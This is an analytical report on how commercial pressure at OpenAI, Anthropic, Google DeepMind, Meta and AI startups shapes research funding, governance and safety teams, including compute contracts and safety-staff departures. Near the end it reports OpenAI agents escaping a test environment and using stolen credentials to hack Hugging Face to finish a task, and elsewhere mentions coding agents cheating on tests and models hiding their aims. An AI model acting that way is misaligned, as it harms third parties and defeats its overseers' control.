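On 17 April 2026, three executives announced they were leaving OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) covers two of them, Peebles and Kevin Weil. Weil had been chief product officer before moving to research to start OpenAI for Science, which built AI tools for scientists. The third, Srinivas Narayanan, was the technology chief for business applications. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* describes his exit as more personal, since he wanted to look after his parents.

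Weil wrote that OpenAI for Science was "being decentralized into other research teams". OpenAI explained that the group's work would go directly to the people responsible for models, products and infrastructure (Quartz, 2026). The group's main product, a workspace for scientists called Prism, had been available only since January. WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company* reports that the Prism team, about ten people, would work for the head of Codex, and that OpenAI planned to put Prism's features into the Codex desktop app.

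A separate science group can protect work that a larger team would postpone, because someone has the job of defending it. It can also isolate that work from the people who train the main models. OpenAI assumes in its explanation that this isolation was the bigger problem. That is harder to accept in full because Prism's staff now work for the head of a coding product, who has coding customers to satisfy.

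Six months later, on 6 October, OpenAI nevertheless posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

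No customer had ordered these proofs, and OpenAI had no obvious way to sell them. The release is strong evidence that the company still uses computing power for work with no planned product. It also suggests that OpenAI kept doing science after breaking up its science group.

It is weaker evidence for the kind of research Tworek wanted to do. A language model produced the mathematics, in a subject where a computer can check many of the answers. Such work fits easily into OpenAI's existing plans because it tests the next model, advertises it and moves the company closer to an automated researcher. A team trying to replace the language model with something else would offer none of those benefits for years, and might never do so. The manuscripts give some support to Pachocki's side of the argument because they show how much further the existing approach could go, but they can't show what the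 alternative would have achieved with the same chips.

### Codex, business customers and Greg Brockman

The main priority of OpenAI's product teams was ChatGPT in December 2025, but by April 2026 it was coding and business customers. The Decoder attributes the change to OpenAI's wish to regain ground from Anthropic. OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas web browser in a single "super app". By August, according to Parekh, finance chief Sarah Friar was telling investors that the company's business side was bigger than its consumer side.

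Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, gained the most authority from these changes. He took over products in April, when Simo went on medical leave, and kept them in July, when she stepped down because of a chronic illness. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026), citing CNBC, called him OpenAI's new second-in-command and reported that the company would not replace Simo. A later reorganisation gave Brockman control of almost all of the commercial operation.

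Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, left in August after eight months in the job. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman told her by phone that her time at the company was ending. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, announced his departure the same week. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* quotes one source who saw the exits as an overdue removal of weak leaders and another who said Brockman aimed to overtake Anthropic among businesses.

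These departures give some reason to doubt the story that salespeople drove researchers out. OpenAI replaced its head of sales in the same year that it lost Tworek. Several people left for medical or family reasons, and their managers may have thought others performed badly. A count of senior exits is therefore weak evidence about research unless it includes why each person left.

The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* lists ChatGPT, Codex and the construction of OpenAI's computing infrastructure among Brockman's new responsibilities. This combination makes his role matter more for research, which Chen still runs. When researchers and customers need the same chips, the executive who represents the customers' side now also manages the building of new capacity. Brockman answers only to Altman, according to Parekh, so Altman would probably have to settle a serious dispute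 between Brockman and Chen.

That need not be bad for researchers. Brockman told reporters in July that he had spent the previous year working on computing power and building models, and was now focusing on the "compute-powered economy". An executive with that background may understand better than a sales manager how much a delayed experiment sets back research. But he now has to overtake Anthropic among business customers, and refusing to lend chips to Codex would make that harder.

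### Google DeepMind and Meta

Exploratory research should be safer at labs inside rich companies if the main threat to it is dependence on product revenue. Google's advertising and cloud businesses can support Google DeepMind whether or not Gemini makes a profit. For years that arrangement gave researchers a lot of freedom. With no obvious product to sell, DeepMind developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the work earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

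DeepMind has taken on more product work since its merger with Google Brain in 2023. Google moved the team that builds the Gemini app into DeepMind in October 2024, so the same organisation now handles basic research and a mass-market chatbot. Based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had also made research harder to publish, with tighter internal vetting and a six-month delay on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

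Unlike a shortage of chips, a publication delay still lets researchers do their work, but outsiders can't check it or build on it for half a year, and the researchers have less to show future employers. Google has an unusually strong reason to delay publication. Its researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the chatbot that now competes with Google's search engine. A parent company can free a lab from having to earn its own money, but it also gives the lab an established business to protect.

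The Decoder suggested that Tworek might fit in well at DeepMind, which implies that DeepMind still has more room for unusual ideas than OpenAI. Tworek himself thought that anyone outside the mainstream would struggle at any of the major labs. Both views are impressions, and neither is backed by figures on how DeepMind divides its staff or chips.

Meta's experience suggests that revenue from other businesses does not always protect AI research. The company earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and for a decade it paid for FAIR, a long-term research group that published most of its work. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared the newer team building its next frontier models. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, announced his departure the following month and started a company to pursue a different approach to AI.

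Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, report that Meta had offered some AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in a few cases reportedly billions. Meta could have kept many FAIR researchers for the price of one such offer, but its leaders chose a smaller organisation aimed at catching up with the leading labs. FAIR's record and independence did not protect it from the cuts, which also reached product and infrastructure teams.

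OpenAI, Google and Meta have very different sources of income, but all three have moved resources towards general models that can compete with the best. Competition between labs therefore seems to explain more of the change than dependence on sales does. Products still intensify that competition, because customers notice quickly when a rival's model is better.

### Startups that began without products

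Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab offer the clearest comparison because both began with large investments and no customers. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, leads Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in 2024. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, leads Thinking Machines, which raised about $2 billion in July 2025.

Kahn and Goldman point out that such startups can give researchers nearly all their computing power because they have no users to serve. Sutskever has also said that Safe Superintelligence might wait to release a product until it makes a fundamental advance in keeping powerful AI safe and controllable. A company that has to report quarterly sales would find that policy hard to sustain.

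But a startup that spends nearly all its budget on research may still fund less of it than a large lab that spends a small share. Anthropic spent about $6 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, or roughly $1 billion a month. At that rate, Thinking Machines' $2 billion would last two months and Safe Superintelligence's $1 billion would last one. If Anthropic devoted only 5% of its R&D compute to exploratory research, it would spend $300 million on it in six months. A startup that spread $1 billion over two years would have $250 million for the same period, and that would also have to cover staff.

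Chips are also harder for startups to get. The established labs buy so many that Nvidia treats them as priority customers, and Google designs its own. A startup needs fewer, but Kahn and Goldman think both startups may still have struggled to get enough for the research they wanted to do.

Keeping staff is the other difficulty. In January 2026, three members of Thinking Machines' founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI. Another cofounder, Andrew Tulloch, had already left for Meta, which had also recruited Daniel Gross from Safe Superintelligence. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines' employees thought the latest departures had more to do with money than anything else. The established labs could offer higher salaries, and shares that employees might soon be able to sell.

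Some people at Thinking Machines had also wanted more products. The same former researcher described frustration over the company's unclear product direction, though the problem had since eased. Its only release at that point was Tinker, a tool that helps researchers and developers adapt openly available models. At OpenAI, Zoph was to report to Simo, and Metz and Schoenholz to Zoph. That put all three on the product side, outside Chen's research organisation. Kahn and Goldman suggest the three may have wanted to do more applied work than Thinking Machines allowed.

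Tworek, who wanted more freedom to explore, left OpenAI in the same month these three returned. Researchers evidently want different things, and some of the most sought-after prefer work that reaches users quickly. A lab without products will therefore attract people like Tworek but may lose people like Zoph.

Starting without products gave both companies more room for exploratory research, because they had no customers using their chips, but it also made them dependent on investors' confidence in a handful of people. Thinking Machines had been discussing a new funding round at a $50 billion valuation when its founders began to leave. The former researcher suspected that Simo had hired them partly to disrupt the round, since venture capitalists dislike it when a founding team breaks up.

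## Contracts, investors and who can overrule commercial aims

Data centres take years to build, so a lab has to order most of its computing power long before it knows how many customers it will have. In an amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments running to 2045, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about 65 times the $13.8 billion that customers had promised Anthropic by the end of September.

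Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little computing capacity, and that revenue may not cover the bills if it orders too much. He said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it should beat about nine times in ten. This caution is costly when sales beat the plan, and probably helps explain why Anthropic rented so much expensive short-term compute in the third quarter.

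### Why sales have to keep growing

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes three cloud companies $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity. Google's and Amazon's contracts include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. For example, if it had spent only $100 billion with Google by July 2033, it would owe the remaining $21.3 billion.

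| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the shortfall, and can cancel only over a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only over a breach or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
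| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | to 2029 | Either side can end the deal in SpaceX's prospectus on 90 days' notice |

Fixed chip bills affect research in two ways. If a third of Anthropic's customers left, researchers could use the chips that had served those customers at almost no extra cost, because Anthropic would be paying for the chips anyway. But the company would have much less revenue to pay for any of its chips, and managers would look for savings elsewhere.

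The payment schedule shows roughly how fast Anthropic's sales need to rise. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue. Another $381 billion or so is due by the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. At October's run-rate of $81 billion, Anthropic's entire revenue would fall short of what it owes these suppliers by an average of $36 billion a year. To keep compute spending at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, it would need sales of about $200 billion a year.

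Fixed costs also magnify the effect of any change in sales. If a lab earns $100 and owes $60 for compute, it has $40 left. A 20% rise in sales increases that to $60, and a 20% fall cuts it to $20. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has so far benefited, because its revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered. But *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) warns that customers can leave much faster than Anthropic can shed its cloud commitments.

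### Why the published totals differ

Rijo notes that Anthropic left its total blank in the first public S-1, and commentators arrived at very different figures. Forlini puts the total at $542 billion to $567 billion, made up of $417 billion in deals with various providers and $125 billion to $150 billion for extra capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Sean identifies the extra capacity as Google's own AI chips.

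Another published total is $630 billion, but it is less clear which contracts it includes. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that total, or roughly $440 billion.

Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. One way to reach that figure is to start with Forlini's range and add the SpaceX deals and $125.2 billion of rent for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic. The total is between $788 billion and $813 billion. This assumes that the $417 billion excludes both items, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

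On 2 November, Anthropic supplied the missing figure, $895.4 billion, for purchases and leases signed both up to and after 30 September. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. Sean found that the company's table of obligations omits the extra Google chips, so its full plans may exceed $1 trillion.

### Suppliers who lend and invest

Some of the companies that sell Anthropic its computing power also finance it. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent for chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes carry 9% annual interest, compounded quarterly, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. Anthropic can use the chips now and pay later, but it will need higher sales or new capital when the notes fall due.

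Google's investment in Anthropic depends more directly on products. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion available immediately and the other $30 billion dependent on milestones (Fortune, 2026). The contract lets Google tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public copy. If a safety decision caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose investment as well as sales.

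Even so, $30 billion is less than a quarter of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of September. Google also has little voting power over the company. Its contract caps its stake at 15%, and Anthropic's business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes.

### How much revenue Anthropic could refuse

At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion, according to Sean. Together these would cover about twice a year's payments on its commitments. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It reported a net loss of about $81 billion for the same period, mainly because a rising share price forced it to revalue notes that Mowshowitz considers effectively shares.

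The third quarter was weaker, with an operating loss of $567 million. Without $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic can easily afford to turn down some business. Customers who broke its rules brought in at most $2.3 billion in nine months, less than 2% of its cash and short-term investments. If it keeps serving them, a shortage of money is not a convincing reason.

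A long slump would be much harder to absorb. If sales stayed at $81 billion a year while the bills rose to an average of $117 billion, the $131.9 billion would cover the gap for less than four years, even if Anthropic had no staff to pay. The company can afford to lose a customer or delay one launch for safety, but a policy that stopped its growth would eventually require new investors or new contracts.

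### What Anthropic owes the public and its investors

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh profit against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its directors can therefore reject a profitable product on safety grounds and defend the decision as part of their job, but they can also approve the product and argue that they struck the right balance.

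Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person harmed by an AI model has other legal claims but cannot sue to make directors give more weight to humanity's long-term benefit.

In its S-1, Anthropic warns investors that profit is not its only aim. On the cover page, it describes the balancing duty and calls its governance structure "novel". Mowshowitz titled one section of his long commentary on the filing "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". But he also thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to "pay real costs for safety". By his reading, Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow the development of frontier models only if the rest of the industry does too.

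Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic lists among its advantages a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This is often true, because businesses pay more for a model that follows instructions reliably. The claim is little help in harder cases, such as deciding whether to turn away a customer or spend another month on tests while a competitor launches.

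Anthropic's amended S-1 added a warning to the risk factors, the section that covers what could hurt the business. The warning is that AI may soon dramatically accelerate the company's research. Rijo explains that such an acceleration would trigger extra rules under Anthropic's safety framework. If those rules later reduced profits, investors who bought shares after the warning would find it harder to claim that the company had misled them.

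### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, a majority, through a special share that carries no right to profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described the original design, in which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and three later.

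The trustees also get advance notice of certain major actions. One is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust can then press its directors to vote against the action, or it can replace them.

It is less clear who can stop an ordinary product release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can block company decisions. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, found no explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board the final say over releasing a dangerous model. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, also quotes Frazier calling the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character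 of those individuals".

The trust also left one of its board seats empty from May 2026, when Jay Kreps resigned, until at least early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could generally break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat, so the vacancy reflects how it used its power more than any limit on that power. It did add a trustee in October, the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

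Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds one special share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The percentage stays the same no matter how many shares the public buys. Two charities have also permanently given Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares.

According to Mowshowitz, founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's trust. Employees get a special class of stock that lets them vote only on limited matters, and they lose it if they join a competitor. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left, and he sees it as a body for good corporate governance with no particular focus on AI safety.

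There is no publicly known case of the trust stopping a product or overruling managers to protect safety. Anthropic's managers, however, refused in early 2026 to drop limits on military uses of Claude, and the US Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. The dispute shows that managers will sometimes accept commercial harm for a principle, but it doesn't show what the trust would do if they chose revenue instead.

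### OpenAI's foundation

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has broader formal powers than Anthropic's trust. OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The foundation owns only 26% of that corporation, but under a memorandum with California's attorney general it can appoint and remove every director. OpenAI would have trouble dropping these terms quietly because it agreed to them with the state.

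The foundation also has explicit power over releases through its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. An internal advisory group first assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, or someone in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To stop an approved launch, the committee has to learn of a problem in time and be willing to overrule the decision.

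Many directors sit on both the foundation's board and the company's. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, thinks this arrangement is stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the foundation mainly handing out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two appointments partly address this concern. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, can observe the company's board meetings but not vote.

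There is no public case of the committee halting a release. OpenAI's board did use its most drastic power when it fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns, so the firing is not an example of directors putting safety above sales.

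It does show how a board can lose even when it has the legal right to act. Staff could threaten to leave and investors could withhold money, and the company needed both the staff and the money. Anthropic gives a similar coalition a formal role, since its founders and employees can outvote the trust without threatening to resign.

### Whether the promises bind anyone

Critics object that almost every safeguard depends on the goodwill of people inside the company. Directors can defend nearly any decision as a reasonable balance, founders can join with employees against the trust, and trustees choose their own successors. Secrecy made this worse for years. According to the LessWrong post, outsiders could not read the trust agreement or rule out a private deal on how the trust would vote. A few weeks after the post, Anthropic addressed much of this criticism by publishing the trust and founder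 agreements with its S-1.

Only three companies have ever given guardians of their mission the power to override investors, according to Fortune's (2026) report on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. One of these arrangements failed badly, another "already melted down once", and the third is Anthropic's. The paper's title refers to Ben & Jerry's, which accuses its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing the brand's chief executive for supporting its political activism. Three cases are too few for a prediction, but they suggest that control over jobs and money can matter more than a written mission.

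Defenders reply that founder control keeps shareholders from forcing the company to put profit first. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic designed the founders' extra votes to help insulate them from outside pressure. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, agrees that this could protect long-term research but objects that it leaves decisions about safety and access to a small group.

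The defenders are right that outside investors can hold at most 49.9% of the general vote and have no say over the trust's four directors. But if Anthropic's founders came to favour sales over safety, their 50.1% would protect that choice too. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement to Zuckerberg's at Meta. Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes, and the company still cut jobs at its long-term research group, FAIR.

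### After the listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They ended the day just above $97, 17% over the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI said in June that it had confidentially filed its own S-1 but had not decided when to list, and it remains private.

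Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had warned that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation. Nobody can tell what an ordinary company with the same revenue would have sold for, but Anthropic's legal form did not prevent a record sale. That legal form will face a harder test if growth slows. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will burn billions of dollars in its first years on the market while asking investors for patience.

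Shareholders who lose patience cannot vote the founders out, but they can sell their shares, which can lower the price. If Anthropic needed another $40 billion to pay its suppliers, it would have to issue about 412 million shares at $97 each, or about 825 million at half that price. A lower price would also reduce the value of employees' shares, making it easier for competitors to hire those employees. The founders therefore have reason to care about quarterly sales even though their voting control is secure.

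## What happens to safety teams

Pressure for quarterly sales affects some kinds of safety work much more than others. Product safety staff keep current products usable. They filter out requests for malware, stop coding agents from deleting customers' files, and decide how a chatbot should answer someone in distress. Long-term safety researchers study risks from later, more capable models. They ask how people could supervise a system whose work they can no longer check, and how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims.

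Sales give a lab more reason to fund product safety than long-term safety research, because product failures soon cost it money. If a coding agent deletes a bank's database, the bank may cancel its contract within weeks, and a manager can weigh that loss against the cost of preventing it. It is harder to justify paying ten researchers to spend three years learning to detect deception in future models. No current customer would pay extra for their work, and it might fail. If it succeeded, competitors could read the paper and use the method for free, so the lab would pay the full cost of research that mostly benefits others.

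Product safety and long-term safety work overlap. A tool that reads a model's written reasoning can catch a coding agent cheating on its tests today, and might catch a more dangerous model later. Some product safety work reduces a lab's sales, at least in the short run. Lonely users will spend less time with a chatbot that tells them to close the app and call a friend. Customers pay for safety that they notice and want, which excludes much long-term work and some product safety work.

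A safety team can lose influence long before anyone closes it. Without enough computing power, it can't test its ideas on large models. If the lab doesn't replace people who leave, the team has to drop projects. If its leader answers to the executive who builds the models, that executive can settle a disagreement before the chief executive hears of it. Even a team with plenty of computing power and staff can learn about a launch too late to change it.

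### The 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a long-term safety team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to find a way of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power for the work.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team's work who said it never received that share. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's computing budget never came close to 20%, as Quartz also reported. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the actual share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

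OpenAI's wording made the promise smaller than it sounded. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. That amount was fixed, so its share of the total would shrink as capacity grew. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, as it roughly did in 2025, a fifth of the 2023 total would be about 7% of capacity after one year and about 2% after two. But the team closed after only ten months, when the pledged amount would still have been about 8% of capacity on the same assumption, at least four times the share the New Yorker reported.

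OpenAI's two other defences are not very convincing, because Superalignment was the team it had created to research aligning superintelligence, and executives were refusing the team's requests. One defence is that OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the chips later in the four years. The other, which OpenAI gave afterwards, is that it had promised the chips to superintelligence alignment research in general rather than to one team.

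Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the team into its wider research (Goldman, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring. OpenAI's leaders replied that they didn't yet know when more capable models would meet their safety bar for release, and that delaying launches for this was fine, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

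Leike's statement is direct evidence of a commercial cause, since he led the team that had asked for the chips, but it gives only one side of the dispute, and nobody has shown where the refused chips went. At least two other causes are plausible. Sutskever had joined the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 and largely disappeared from view after Altman returned, so the team had lost a powerful advocate for reasons that had little to do with sales. By Tech Brew's account, Altman has also admitted that much traditional thinking about AI safety doesn't fit his outlook. A chief executive who doubts a field's methods might refuse it chips even without commercial pressure.

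### Teams that OpenAI closed or merged

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". His estimate is more than two years old, but OpenAI has published no better count.

Since then, OpenAI has repeatedly moved safety-related staff into other parts of the company.

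| Team | Purpose | What happened | Where the work or staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Closed in May 2024 | Wider research |
| AGI Readiness | Judging how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Closed in October 2024 | Other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Closed in early 2026 | Other teams |
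| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks | Reportedly closed in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Senior staff in existing teams |

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. His warning is serious, but it doesn't show that products caused the closure. OpenAI also disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of only seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, whose author discloses having a partner at Anthropic. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026. There is also little evidence that OpenAI disbanded this team for commercial reasons.

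Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* says executives often set up safety teams with enthusiasm, then slowly cut their funding as commercial incentives take over. Some employees protest in public, and the company dissolves the team while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The article draws parallels with Meta and with Google's AI ethics team. Superalignment fits this pattern closely, since OpenAI refused it chips before the protest and the closure. There is no comparable record of shrinking budgets for the other three teams.

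The merger of July 2026 is more clearly connected to the pace of product launches. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Chen's explanation, which Gizmodo quoted from Wired, was that safety had become harder to coordinate because the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter. Commercial competition is one cause of that faster pace, though a lab competing only for scientific credit might also hurry.

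The merger could help safety, because safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can fix a problem early, while a separate team may see only the finished version. But it could also hurt, because Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety. If a safety test threatens to delay a model, she has to weigh the safety concern against the delay herself, and her superiors may never hear the argument for waiting.

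Reports conflict on whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its subjects among senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. Different people are responsible for different subjects in both accounts, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

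Dividing the work this way could make combined risks easier to miss. A model that falls just short of OpenAI's danger thresholds for both cybersecurity and self-improvement might still be dangerous if it could break out of a test environment and also improve its own code. Jain can combine the results, but unless someone does so before each launch, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will have little information when it decides whether to halt a release.

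In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed to finish a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, describes the Preparedness change as part of a restructuring. OpenAI made the change while preparing to sell shares, so a commercial motive is plausible. But companies also merge teams whose work overlaps. Without figures for the staff and chips assigned to these tests before and after July, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI cut the work or only rearranged it.

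### Why safety leaders left

Andrea Vallone's exit from OpenAI in the winter of 2025–26 concerned product safety. She led model policy research, and two people familiar with her departure told the Financial Times that she had an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users becoming attached to ChatGPT. The Irish Times, which carried the report, said ChatGPT had 800 million users. If one in a thousand became harmfully attached, that would be 800,000 people, too many for staff to review individually.

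OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained, but warmth can also deepen users' attachment to a chatbot. This made the task harder for Vallone's team, which would have had to limit a quality that many users had just asked for.

The Financial Times counted Vallone among the people who left over OpenAI's shift of resources to ChatGPT. That explanation fits her less well than it fits Jerry Tworek, because she worked on ChatGPT itself, while he couldn't get enough chips for work outside the main projects. Commercial pressure may have made her job impossible, but the difficulty of the subject may have done so too. A long conversation with a chatbot may comfort one lonely person and isolate another, and a model can't easily detect which is happening. Vallone did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

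Several more senior people left in the summer of 2026. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July. On 10 July, four days after Achiam's resignation, news came that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Heidecke had held the job for two years, and his work covered both training current models and testing for dangerous capabilities. In August, the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year.

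Axios links that summer's leadership changes to OpenAI's expected share sale, but its sources were mainly explaining Greg Brockman's push to win business customers, which is more relevant to the removal of a sales chief than to the exit of an ethicist. There is no public evidence that the push for sales drove out Heidecke or Bakalar. Chen's memo explains why OpenAI reorganised the teams around Heidecke's departure but not why he left. Losing so many leaders at once can still weaken safety work, because their successors need time to learn which warnings to take seriously and whom to tell.

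There is much stronger evidence that David Robinson's resignation in October was linked to products, because he described the link himself. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. He wanted the kind of rigour that nuclear plants require, and he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI answered that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. This is one person's account, but Robinson's job put him in an unusually good position to see how launch schedules affected safety work.

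### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager.

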